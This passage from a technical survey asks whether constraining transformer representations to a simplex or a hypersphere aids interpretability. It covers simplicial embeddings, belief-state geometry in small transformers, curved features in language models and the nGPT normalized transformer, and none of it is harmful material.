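The same equivalence undermines the case for readability. Softmax reverses the log-ratio transform. Exponentiating each entry of clr(x) gives xᵢ times a common factor, and dividing by the total removes that factor. Conversely, applying softmax to any vector v whose entries sum to zero and then taking log-ratios returns v. The interior points of the simplex therefore correspond one-to-one with the zero-sum vectors.

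With 512 coordinates, the zero-sum vectors form an ordinary flat space of 511 dimensions. The constraint removes one dimension and doesn't restrict how the model uses the other 511. It should therefore barely increase the loss, but by itself it also adds very little structure for a reader to use.

Putting a model's residual stream on the simplex need not make the model easier to understand. We could do this to a trained GPT-2 by applying softmax to every stream vector, replacing each addition with a multiplication and renormalization, and taking log-ratios before each block. In exact arithmetic the outputs would be identical, because GPT-2's blocks and output layer read the stream through LayerNorm, which already discards the one dimension that the constraint removes.

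The rotation problem also returns, because rotating a vector within the zero-sum space gives another zero-sum vector, which corresponds to another valid point on the simplex. For example, a quarter turn takes (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.16, 0.73, 0.11). The model can compute the same function with different "probabilities" in its stream, so the geometry alone doesn't give a value of 0.73 in the second entry a fixed meaning.

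Log-ratios also exclude the corners and faces that made the simplex attractive, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The stream can come close to a corner, but with 512 entries, raising one to 0.99 while the others share the rest equally requires a gap of about 10.8 in log-ratio coordinates. If the coordinates instead look like draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest entry is only about 0.025.

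Training might produce gaps that large for reasons unrelated to the text. If the outlier coordinates of ordinary transformers also appeared in log-ratio space, and were positive, softmax would put nearly all the weight on the same few entries for every text. The stream would appear to be at a corner that carried no information about the text.

Something else would have to give the axes a meaning. A sparsity penalty on the simplex entries would partly do this, because its value would change under rotation. The built-in bias towards vocabulary tokens that Mehta mentions in the comments on *Interpretable by Design* might also help. The public description of the transformer includes neither. The released code is an isolated component of a larger private codebase, so the full model may contain more, but no loss or readability figures for it appear to be public. The simplexes studied by the research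 group Simplex (2025) are different, because training produces them in ordinary transformers without any constraint.

*Geometry-Preserving Neural Architectures on Manifolds with Boundary* (2026) pursues a more general version of the same goal. It adapts standard layers so that their outputs stay in a given set, while requiring that the network can still approximate any sufficiently regular map from the set to itself. This flexibility is desirable for performance, but it means the network can still arrange its features within the set in ways that nobody can interpret.

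### Many small simplexes in one layer

The best evidence that a simplex constraint can improve performance comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues constrained one layer in agents that control simulated robots or play Atari games (*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, 2025, published at ICLR 2026).

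Their agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic learns partly from its own later estimates, so its training targets keep changing as the agent changes. This can cause representation collapse, in which many neurons become inactive and the activations vary along fewer directions.

A simplicial embedding divides a layer's output into L groups of V numbers and applies softmax within each group, so each group lies on its own small simplex. A temperature controls how sharp the softmax is. In the Atari agents, a layer of 512 numbers was split into 128 groups of four.

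Grouping avoids two of the problems with a single large simplex. First, features can occur together without ambiguity, because one group could represent the language of a text while another represents whether a quotation is open. (With groups of two, the set is essentially the cube that Mehta put aside.) Second, the activations are much larger. When every group is uniform, each entry is 0.25 and the whole vector has length 5.7, whereas a uniform vector on one simplex with 512 entries has length 0.044.

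The team first tested the idea on image classification, shuffling the labels every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to imitate moving targets. The ordinary network developed more inactive neurons and its activations spread over fewer directions. Simplicial embeddings reduced both effects.

They then added the embeddings to FastTD3, an actor-critic method built for fast training, and ran it on five simulated humanoid tasks with six random seeds each. The agents learned faster and reached higher final rewards. The gains were clear when the constraint was on the actor or on both the actor and the critic, and more moderate when it was on the critic alone. Simplicial embeddings also did better than two standard ways of making activations discrete, Gumbel-softmax with straight-through gradients and vector quantization. The team suspects these did worse because they rely on approximate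 gradients.

On a larger set of humanoid tasks, the embeddings improved FastTD3, FastSAC and a FastTD3 variant that already used hyperspherical normalization. They also improved PPO, a widely used policy-learning method, on 28 Atari games and on simulated robot control. PQN, which learns only value estimates, improved on a few games but showed no consistent gain overall. The embeddings added negligible computation, but users have to choose L, V and the temperature.

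The reason the constraint helps is less certain. One explanation is that softmax limits the size of the activations. A critic whose last step is linear can produce arbitrarily large estimates if its inputs grow without limit. But the benefit was largest in the actor, so runaway estimates in the critic can't fully explain it. The team also found that the actor's activations spread over more directions, which suggests that the constraint helps preserve variety.

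These findings transfer only in part to a simplex-constrained residual stream. The agents apply softmax once, near the end of the network, so the network doesn't have to preserve differences between inputs through many constrained layers. The team did not test language models, and the embeddings appear to solve the problem of moving targets, which is much less prominent when a model learns to predict a fixed body of text.

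The experiments also did not test readability. On two humanoid tasks, activations in the constrained layer became sparser and more sharply peaked during training, as someone hoping to read the corners would want. But the team did not examine what any coordinate responded to, nor did they change one to see how the agent's behaviour shifted. A group that settles firmly on its third corner might be tracking whether the robot's left foot is on the ground, or some mixture of joint angles that has no name.

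## The shapes that unconstrained transformers learn

An imposed shape should do less damage if a model would have formed something like it anyway. The research group Simplex has looked for such shapes in small transformers trained on data from a known random process, which lets the researchers calculate in advance what an ideal predictor would have to track. In several of these models, they found simplexes that nobody had built in.

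### Belief states

The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each place in this cycle.

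An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, called a belief state, is a point on a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three states.

| Tokens seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

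The second row follows from the first by Bayes' rule. If the process was at the fixed 1, it was certain to emit a 1, which contributes 1/3. If it was at the random bit, it emitted a 1 half the time, which contributes 1/6. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3. In general, if η is the belief state as a row vector and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving between each pair of states, the new belief state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

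In the first and third rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two tokens can both be 0 only in the first row. A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next token would lose this difference and predict the token after that less accurately.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. It stays in the same state 90 percent of the time and emits the token that matches its new state 85 percent of the time. After the token A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and after A and then B, it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). When plotted, the belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal inside the triangle.

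The team trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token. For every input, they recorded the final residual stream vector a and calculated the correct belief state b. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c for which Wa + c came closest to b on average. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

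A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the study included controls. The fit held when W was found using 20 percent of the data and tested on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression map every point to the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved during training, and lower loss went with lower regression error. This correlation doesn't show that the shape itself lowers the loss.

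In a second process, with five hidden states, many belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. No single layer held the full geometry, but the regression recovered it from the residual streams of all layers together.

The regression finds a simplex in any orientation, so the result doesn't mean any single coordinate of the residual stream is readable. The regression also requires knowing the hidden states beforehand. The processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues expect the full simplex for natural language to have more dimensions than the stream.

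### How attention bends the shape

Each new belief state depends on the previous one, so calculating it takes one step per token. Attention instead handles all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the form that belief updating takes under this restriction:

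r = Pr(S) + Σₛ [Pr(S | zₛ) − Pr(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state and zₛ is the token at position s. The formula starts from the probabilities before any token has appeared and adds a separate correction for each token, ignoring how the tokens interact.

In one version of Mess3, the emitted token matches the state 60 percent of the time, and the process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15. Observing one A changes the belief state from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), a correction of (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). Each further step multiplies this correction by 1 − 3 × 0.15, or 0.55. After A and then B, adding the reduced correction for A and the full correction for B to the starting belief state gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the correct belief state is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

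One-layer transformers followed this scheme closely. Their attention weights shrank by about the predicted factor with each step back, almost regardless of the tokens. Immediately after attention, the stream held the distorted fractal that the formula predicts, and the feed-forward block then transformed it into the correct one.

The formula fitted less well when tokens were very informative, and the sum can then fall outside the simplex. With the 90 and 85 percent settings from the first experiment, for example, seeing A twice gives the first state a "probability" of 1.29. An ordinary stream can hold such a value until the feed-forward block corrects it, but a stream confined to the simplex can't.

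The same experiments include a small case in which a non-negativity constraint measurably hurt some models. If the process changes state often enough, the factor 1 − 3x (where x is the probability of moving to each other state) becomes negative, and some earlier tokens have to count against the states they match, but attention weights can't be negative. Models with one attention head learned only part of the geometry and predicted worse, while models with a second head, which wrote in the opposite direction, learned all of it.

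### Several small shapes instead of one large one

Real text depends on many things at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, imitated this by running five independent processes side by side and giving each combination of their outputs its own token. The model's vocabulary had 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one stood for five outputs.

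Tracking one process takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes ten, while tracking all their combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1, or 242. In a model with a 120-dimensional stream, 11 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance after training, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Models with 480 dimensions had room for the joint representation and still separated the processes. The five subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another. Three of the subspaces held the Mess3 triangle. The other two processes belong to a more general class whose states aren't ordinary probabilities, so a simplex doesn't describe them.

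The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, and this uncertainty links the five processes, so tracking them separately loses information. At every noise level, the models still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but gradually spread into further dimensions as the loss fell when there was more. A hard limit of ten dimensions would probably have made little difference at first and then prevented this later improvement.

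*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the work to processes that respond to each other's outputs, and tested whether the models use these subspaces. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream that tracked one process with its value from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief state required, but such edits did not work well for some other processes.

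Separation also depends on what the tokens reveal. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one process's outputs from the training sequences, the ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In the trained models, the number of dimensions needed to hold 95 percent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average. Written text leaves out much of what produced it, so models trained on it may show less separation than models trained on these synthetic sequences.

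### Searching a language model for simplexes

For a model trained on natural text, nobody has a list of hidden states to use in a regression. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore searched for simplexes without such a list, in layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B.

Levinson started with a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and grouped those whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. He then used a small network to try to reconstruct each group's contribution to the stream as a mixture of a few corners. Thirteen groups looked enough like a simplex to test further, eleven with three corners and two with four. Three random groups of features also passed the same screening, which Levinson ran for comparison.

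A group of features can look like a simplex without representing a mixture. Suppose one feature responds to instructions, another to advertising and a third to metadata, and they are active at different times. Their activations might fill out a triangle, but the position in the triangle would carry no more information than the best single feature. Levinson therefore tested whether the position or the best single feature better predicted the model's probabilities for 50 tokens.

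| Test | Candidate groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like a simplex | 13 | 3 |
| Position predicted better near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Position predicted better in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| Passed at least one prediction test | 5 | 0 |
| Also scored above every random group in steering | 1 | – |

The contrast with the random groups is weaker than it looks. Three groups picked at random from the 16 would have a 29 percent chance of including none of the five that passed. The prediction test also compares a position calculated from a group of features with one feature at a time, so combining several features might be enough to predict better, whether or not they form a simplex. Levinson raises this possibility for one of the strongest groups.

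Four of the five remaining groups didn't reach the steering test because their corners couldn't be labelled reliably enough. The fifth seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. Pushing activations between the first- and third-person corners often changed the generated text as expected. But the evaluating model could rarely identify text from the second-person corner, and inside the triangle, position was a worse predictor than the best single feature. This group looks more like a line between first and third person than a triangle.

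The search may also have missed real simplexes. On a small synthetic model with five known components, the same method found all five, but only approximately. Levinson presents the results as preliminary evidence, and they come from one layer of one model.

### Circles and curves

The evidence for other shapes is stronger. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The averages for the weekdays formed a loop in the right order, as Engels and others had already found, and so did those for the months. Letters and ages formed open curves. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists similar curves for historical years.

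Changing the activations shows that these shapes affect the output. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the loop from one weekday to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it straight across the loop, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more complicated curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where a line ends in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Deleting this six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next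 token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, while a single line would make nearby counts too hard to tell apart. Bending the curve through a few dimensions separates them better. As a side effect, when the gap between two counts grows, their vectors first become less similar, until they point in partly opposite directions, and then become similar again.

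### Why a circle fits badly on labelled axes

Suppose we place the twelve months on a circle of radius 1 and compare January's distance from three other months under different encodings:

| Encoding | To February | To April | To July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.52 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Simplex with one corner per month | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Non-negative cone, each circle axis split into a positive and a negative part | 0.52 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
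| Non-negative cone, circle shifted until no entry is negative | 0.52 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

With one corner per month, all months are equally far apart, which loses the order of the year. Splitting the axes keeps neighbours close but makes July no further from January than April is. Shifting the circle preserves every distance, but neither coordinate stands for a month, and a zero in the first coordinate means July rather than the absence of a feature.

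Points in a simplex can also form a loop if each month is represented by a mixture of its own vertex and those of its neighbours. Llama's output probabilities for weekdays roughly follow this pattern, with most of the probability on the correct day and some on the days next to it. In a hidden layer, such a mixture would be as ambiguous as other interior points of a simplex. A mixture centred on Tuesday, for example, could represent Tuesday itself or evidence divided among Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

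A sparse non-negative code represents a curve better if its features' directions can overlap. In the line-break study, ten features covered the whole curve, usually with two active at a time, and combining them reproduced the curve with slight kinks. But each feature represents a stretch of the curve, so a reader has to put the stretches in order to see that together they represent a count.

### Constraining part of the stream

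The triangle in the first experiment takes up two of the stream's 64 dimensions and leaves the rest free. If the whole stream lay on one simplex, the values for everything the model represents would have to sum to 1. Even the five synthetic processes would need a joint simplex with 243 corners, about twice the number of coordinates in their 120-dimensional stream.

The learned shapes are closer to the many small simplexes of simplicial embeddings than to Mehta's single large one. A designer could reserve some blocks of the stream for small simplexes and others for circles, and leave the rest unconstrained. The designer would have to choose the number and size of the blocks before training, and nobody knows the right values for natural text. The constraint would also have to apply at the right depth, since the stream's shape between attention and the feed-forward block differs from its shape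 afterwards. The studies of learned shapes did not train constrained models, so they don't show how much such a design would increase the loss.

### Tools that assume a shape

A defender of imposed constraints can reply that interpreting an unconstrained model also involves geometric assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues show that common sparse autoencoders apply a linear map to the activations and then project the result onto a fixed set. This set is the non-negative cone for the standard ReLU version and the sparse non-negative cone for the TopK version.

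A ReLU feature switches on along one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept that other concepts surround. TopK always allows the same number of active features, which is too few for a concept that varies in many dimensions. An alternative called SpaDE measures an activation's distance from each of a set of learned points and projects the negated distances onto a simplex. On synthetic clusters, SpaDE isolated concepts that the ReLU version missed and adapted the number of active features to each concept.

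Sparse autoencoders have particular trouble with curves. Goodfire describes a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split it into 23 features, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", legal party names and boundaries between XML tags. None of the labels was about rhyme. Levinson's search also started from autoencoder features, so it could have missed simplexes that the autoencoder had split in this way.

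If an interpretability tool assumes the wrong shape, the model still works as before, and researchers can try another tool on the same activations. If the architecture imposes the wrong shape, the model may lose accuracy or learn to encode the information in a way nobody can read. A built-in constraint does have one advantage, which is that the model computes with the constrained coordinates themselves, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately and may leave out something the model uses.

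## The hypersphere: nGPT and its successors

Engineers have developed sphere-constrained models much further than simplex-constrained ones, though not for interpretability. A team at the chip company NVIDIA introduced the normalized transformer, or nGPT, to speed up training (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025). Every stream vector and nearly every weight vector in it has length 1. Later versions have up to 30 billion parameters, so there is good evidence on the drawbacks of constraining the whole stream, but much less on whether doing so makes models easier to interpret.

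### How nGPT stays on the sphere

A weight matrix that reads the stream is a stack of vectors, each with as many entries as the stream. A neuron's input is the dot product of one of these vectors with the stream vector. After every training step, nGPT divides each weight vector by its length, so the dot product becomes the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. It does the same to the vectors that neurons and attention heads write to the stream, and to the token embeddings at the input and output. Some training software keeps a separate copy of the weights for the optimizer, and Loshchilov and colleagues warn that a common bug is to normalize only the model's copy, which leaves the optimizer's unconstrained.

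An ordinary transformer adds a block's output to the stream vector h. nGPT first rescales the output to length 1, which gives a vector b, and then moves h part of the way towards it:

h ← Norm(h + α(b − h))

Norm divides a vector by its length. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), b is (1, 0) and the step size α is 0.2. Moving h a fifth of the way to b gives (0.68, 0.64), which has length 0.93, and Norm rescales it to (0.73, 0.69). This approximates moving along the surface of the sphere. Using the exact formula for the arc made each training step about 10 percent slower and lowered the loss by only 0.08 percent.

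The model learns a separate step size α for every coordinate of the residual stream in every block. In a 24-layer model, the step sizes averaged 0.25 for attention blocks and 0.37 for feed-forward blocks. In a 36-layer model, which takes more steps, they averaged 0.20 and 0.32.

Because nGPT fixes all vector lengths, it doesn't need the usual RMSNorm or LayerNorm. It also doesn't need weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, or warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training.

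### Putting scale back

Cosines are too small for some of the transformer's non-linear steps. The output layer computes the cosine between the final stream vector and the embedding of each of 32,000 tokens, then applies softmax. Even if the right token had a cosine of 1 and every other token −1, softmax would give the right token a probability of only 0.0002. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's cosine by a learned factor. In one 0.5-billion-parameter model, these factors averaged 61. If every token had a factor of 61, a token whose cosine exceeded all others by 0.3 would get a probability above 0.99.

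The feed-forward blocks have a similar problem. They use the function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x/2 when x is near zero. Its inputs are cosines between unit vectors, and for random vectors with 1,024 entries these are typically about 0.025 in absolute value, so the block would be almost linear. Multiplying the inputs by √1024, or 32, and by a learned factor restores the nonlinearity. In attention, nGPT also normalizes and then rescales the queries and keys (the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another).

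These factors add about 0.2 million parameters to a 468-million-parameter model, and the model does almost as well without most of them. When Loshchilov and colleagues fixed the attention and feed-forward factors at 1 and used a single learned factor for the output, the loss rose by 0.4 percent.

### How many training steps it saves

The original experiments compared nGPT with an ordinary transformer at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on a public dataset of web text, with the learning rate tuned for each. With a context of about 4,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter nGPT needed 20,000 steps to reach a loss that the ordinary model reached after 200,000.

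JoeLi12345 (2025) then repeated the work at 0.5 billion parameters in an open GitHub repository, also called *nGPT*, with sponsorship from Nous Research. The savings were smaller:

| Context length | Fewer steps, Loshchilov and colleagues | Fewer steps, JoeLi12345 | Extra time per nGPT step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1k tokens | 4 times | 1.5–2 times | – |
| 4k tokens | 10 times | 4 times | 80 percent |
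| 8k tokens | 20 times | – | 60 percent |

JoeLi12345 estimated these savings by eye from graphs and attributes the gap to number formats. NVIDIA's team stored the weight matrices in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, while the reproduction used 32-bit numbers. The reproduction's nGPT closely matched the published results, but its ordinary transformer did better than NVIDIA's. According to the notes to NVIDIA's public code, which JoeLi12345 quotes, bfloat16 weights hurt the ordinary model far more than nGPT. Much of nGPT's original advantage therefore came from comparing it with a weakened baseline.

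Training length may explain part of the gap. The reproduction's estimates are for about 200 billion tokens, compared with about 400 billion in the original, and JoeLi12345 saw larger savings in longer runs.

If each step takes 80 percent longer at 4k context, a fourfold reduction in steps cuts training time by a factor of only about 2.2. NVIDIA's team expected better-optimized code and larger models to reduce the extra time per step.

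*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (NeurIPS 2025) avoids most of the overhead by measuring vector lengths less often. In high dimensions, random vectors of a given kind all have nearly the same length, so a model can divide by the expected length. For example, if unit vectors h and b are at right angles and α is 0.2, the mixture 0.8h + 0.2b has length 0.82. If their cosine is 0.3 instead, the length is 0.88, and dividing by 0.82 leaves a vector about 7 percent too long. The method also limits the lengths of the weight vectors instead of fixing them.

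This approximate version trained up to 40 percent faster than an ordinary transformer, with only 3 percent more running time. Because that baseline normalized queries and keys, which is known to help stabilize training, 40 percent is probably a fairer guide than the original tenfold figure. The drawback for interpretability is that the residual stream's length is only roughly 1.

### Larger models and 4-bit arithmetic

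*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with models at six sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary of the text, and mixture-of-experts blocks, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. The largest model uses about 3.2 billion parameters per token and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its validation loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the unnormalized model, and it matched that model's final loss with about half as many tokens. The overhead had fallen to about 6 percent.

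The sphere doesn't account for all of nGPT's gains. Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, and they stopped most weight vectors from turning by more than 1 degree per step. One of the optimizer changes, tested on its own within nGPT, reduced the number of training tokens needed by 15 to 20 percent. Because their compute was limited, they didn't test every other component separately.

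One of those ingredients corrects a side effect of the sphere constraint. In an earlier nGPT with 8 billion parameters, the learned factors at the output kept growing through 4 trillion tokens of training. Fixing every vector's length had moved the growth into these factors, where it was easy to find. The factors multiply every gradient that flows back into the network, so their growth acted like a hidden increase in the learning rate. The new recipe divides the factors by their average when it computes gradients and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

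*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) compares nGPT with an ordinary transformer, training both with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. At 30 billion parameters, in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the two had similar training losses. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that nGPT starts slowly and catches up later, so a comparison partway through training could understate its advantage. But a 1.2-billion-parameter pair trained on a trillion tokens also had nearly equal losses, 1.46 for nGPT and 1.47 for the ordinary model. The sphere itself doesn't appear to raise the loss. The twofold saving probably depends on the rest of the training recipe.

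The study's main subject was training in 4-bit arithmetic, which is fast but rounds numbers severely. Ordinary transformers need extra operations to cope, such as randomly mixing coordinates to break up outliers. The normalized model trained stably without them:

| 1.2-billion-parameter model | Loss | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 1.47 | 45.2 | 33.7 |
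| Normalized, 16-bit | 1.46 | 45.5 | 36.2 |
| Ordinary, 4-bit with extra operations | 1.52 | 42.6 | 29.5 |
| Normalized, 4-bit without them | 1.50 | 43.6 | 35.6 |

Both models lose accuracy on both tests, but the ordinary one loses more. All the scores are well above the 25 percent that guessing would give on MMLU, which has four choices per question.

Training also became more stable. In a separate 3.6-billion-parameter comparison, nGPT reached almost the same final loss over a wide range of learning rates, and the same rate was best in both 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The ordinary model's best rate was 16 times higher in 4-bit than in 16-bit, so developers would have to search for it again when changing precision. At 1 billion parameters and 8k context, the original nGPT was sensitive to the learning rate until NVIDIA's team changed how fast the model learned its step sizes.

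### What a fixed length takes away

Ordinary normalization already fixes the length of each block's input, apart from learned scales. nGPT removes only the length that the residual stream builds up from layer to layer, which makes it less surprising that the constraint does little harm.

The stream's length determines how far a new output can turn it. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle, a stream of length 10 turns by about 6 degrees, while a stream of length 1 turns by 45 degrees. An ordinary model can therefore protect information about one token from later blocks by writing it strongly. In nGPT, the step sizes limit the turn, and they are the same for every token.

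It is also harder for an nGPT block to leave the residual stream unchanged. An ordinary block can do this by outputting a vector close to zero. nGPT scales even a tiny output to length 1, so a block can leave the stream unchanged only by outputting the vector that is already there.

A model on the sphere can preserve the absolute strength of a feature by using a spare dimension. Suppose feature 1 lies along the first axis and nothing else is active. In two dimensions, strength 0.2 gives (0.2, 0) and strength 1 gives (1, 0), which become the same vector when rescaled to length 1. A third entry that takes up the remaining length keeps them distinct, so the weak case becomes (0.2, 0, 0.98) and the strong one (1, 0, 0). More generally, a sphere in 1,024 dimensions has room for every vector of length up to 1 in 1,023 dimensions. The constraint therefore removes one dimension out of 1,024, much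 as the log-ratio version of the simplex did.

Nobody has shown that nGPT uses a spare dimension like this. If it does, that coordinate will appear to respond to almost everything, because it falls whenever anything else rises.

### Features that share one length

Without such a reserve, a fixed length makes features compete. Suppose the stream is (0.6, 0.8) and each entry is the reading for one feature. A block adds 1 to the first entry, which gives (1.6, 0.8), and renormalizing gives about (0.89, 0.45). The second reading has fallen from 0.8 to 0.45 although nothing acted on it. (nGPT's real update moves towards a target, but it ends with the same division.)

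In an ordinary transformer, the second entry falls about as much in the input to later blocks, because normalization rescales the copy of the stream they receive. But the stream itself still holds (1.6, 0.8), so if a later block subtracts 1 from the first entry, the stream returns to (0.6, 0.8). On the sphere, subtracting 1 from the first entry of (0.89, 0.45) and renormalizing gives (−0.23, 0.97), so the second block hasn't undone the first and both readings are now wrong.

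This complicates a common method of interpretation. Because an ordinary stream is a sum, researchers can split the final vector into what each block added. An nGPT stream is still a weighted sum, but every update shrinks all the earlier terms by an amount that depends on the token. With the 24-layer model's average step sizes, the original embedding would make up less than 1 percent of the final vector if every output were at right angles to the stream. In an ordinary stream with 48 outputs, each as long as the embedding and all at right angles, it would make up one seventh. Real outputs overlap with what is already in the stream, and blocks can write old information again, so the true figure could be much higher, but researchers would have to track the shrinking through every layer to find it.

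Steering becomes harder to interpret for the same reason. Adding a direction for French to the stream also shrinks everything else in it, and the output may change because of the added direction or the shrinking. Ordinary models have this problem too, when a block normalizes its input.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, worked out when features can avoid such interference. They studied ordinary transformers that normalize the stream before each attention block. Suppose a stream vector is the sum of three parts, which represent a token's position, its type and the type of the token before it. An attention head that looks for the previous token needs only the position. Its weights can filter out the other two parts, but the division by the total length has already happened, so the head receives

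x_position / |x_position + x_type + x_previous|

All three parts affect the denominator, so the head can read its input without interference only if the total length is the same for every combination of position and types. Menary and colleagues prove that this requires each part to have a constant length and be at right angles to the others. They call this arrangement orthogonal spheres.

The arrangement uses up dimensions. A one-dimensional part can take only two values, such as 0.5 and −0.5, so it can represent whether a quotation is open but not how confident the model is about it. A two-dimensional part is a circle, which would suit the months of the year. The surface of an ordinary ball needs three dimensions, so a five-dimensional stream can hold a circle and one such surface, but not two such surfaces.

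nGPT fixes the total length exactly, but that isn't enough to meet the condition. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.89, 0.45) both have length 1, and the reading for the second feature still differs. Each part has to keep its own length, and training has to discover that arrangement in nGPT just as it does in an ordinary model.

nGPT's design does protect attention scores from the shared denominator. It normalizes queries and keys after applying the weights that produce them from the residual stream. If a head's weights extract only the position, this normalization divides the position by its own length and cancels the shared denominator, so attention scores can depend on position alone. The values that the head copies from the chosen token are still divided by the shared denominator, as are the inputs to feed-forward neurons.

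How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on addition problems and found that 90 percent of the stream vectors, weighted by attention received, had lengths within 20 percent of the median. This roughly matches the theory's prediction but leaves room for interference. They then simulated interference by randomly changing the lengths of the queries, keys and copied information. A 1 percent change throughout the model reduced accuracy by 10 percent or more. When they applied the noise to one layer at a time, it had to reach 11 percent before 1 percent of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to a different token. They didn't observe real features interfering with each other.

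They also trained a version that normalizes queries, keys and copied information after filtering, which in theory removes the need for orthogonal spheres. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version on familiar problems (91.0 percent compared with 91.4), but less accurate on problems more complex than those it had trained on (46.8 percent compared with 66.7). Freeing features from a shared length didn't help this model, though results from one small model on one task aren't conclusive.

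### What a reader gains

The sphere does give bounded readings, which was one of Mehta's requirements. A neuron's input in nGPT is a cosine, so it can be compared with the cosines between random directions. In 1,024 dimensions, those have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a value of 0.2 is more than six standard deviations from zero. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT's token embeddings form clusters. Keeping vectors spread evenly over the sphere would take a separate constraint.

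Researchers can also calculate cosines in an ordinary model by dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. nGPT has the advantage of computing with the cosines directly, so a neuron can't respond strongly just because its weight vector is long. A neuron's learned scaling factors can still strengthen its response, so researchers have to look them up, but there are only one or two per neuron.

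The learned step sizes are easier to interpret. If α is 0.2 for some coordinate, the update before renormalization keeps 80 percent of the old value and adds 20 percent of the block's normalized output. Rescaling the block's output weights doesn't change this, because nGPT normalizes the output. In designs that multiply a block's output by a learned number without normalizing it, the number is hard to interpret, because making the weights ten times larger and the number ten times smaller would give the same result. Step sizes measure how much influence a block has, but not what information it contributes.

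The sphere itself singles out no axis, so it gives a reader no particular directions to examine. nGPT does single out axes, because it uses a separate step size for each coordinate. Suppose two coordinates have step sizes of 0.1 and 0.5. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same update moves each new coordinate by 0.3 times its own gap to the target plus or minus 0.2 times the other's, depending on the direction of the rotation. Separate step sizes for the new coordinates can't reproduce this update, so nGPT's original axes are special in a formal sense.

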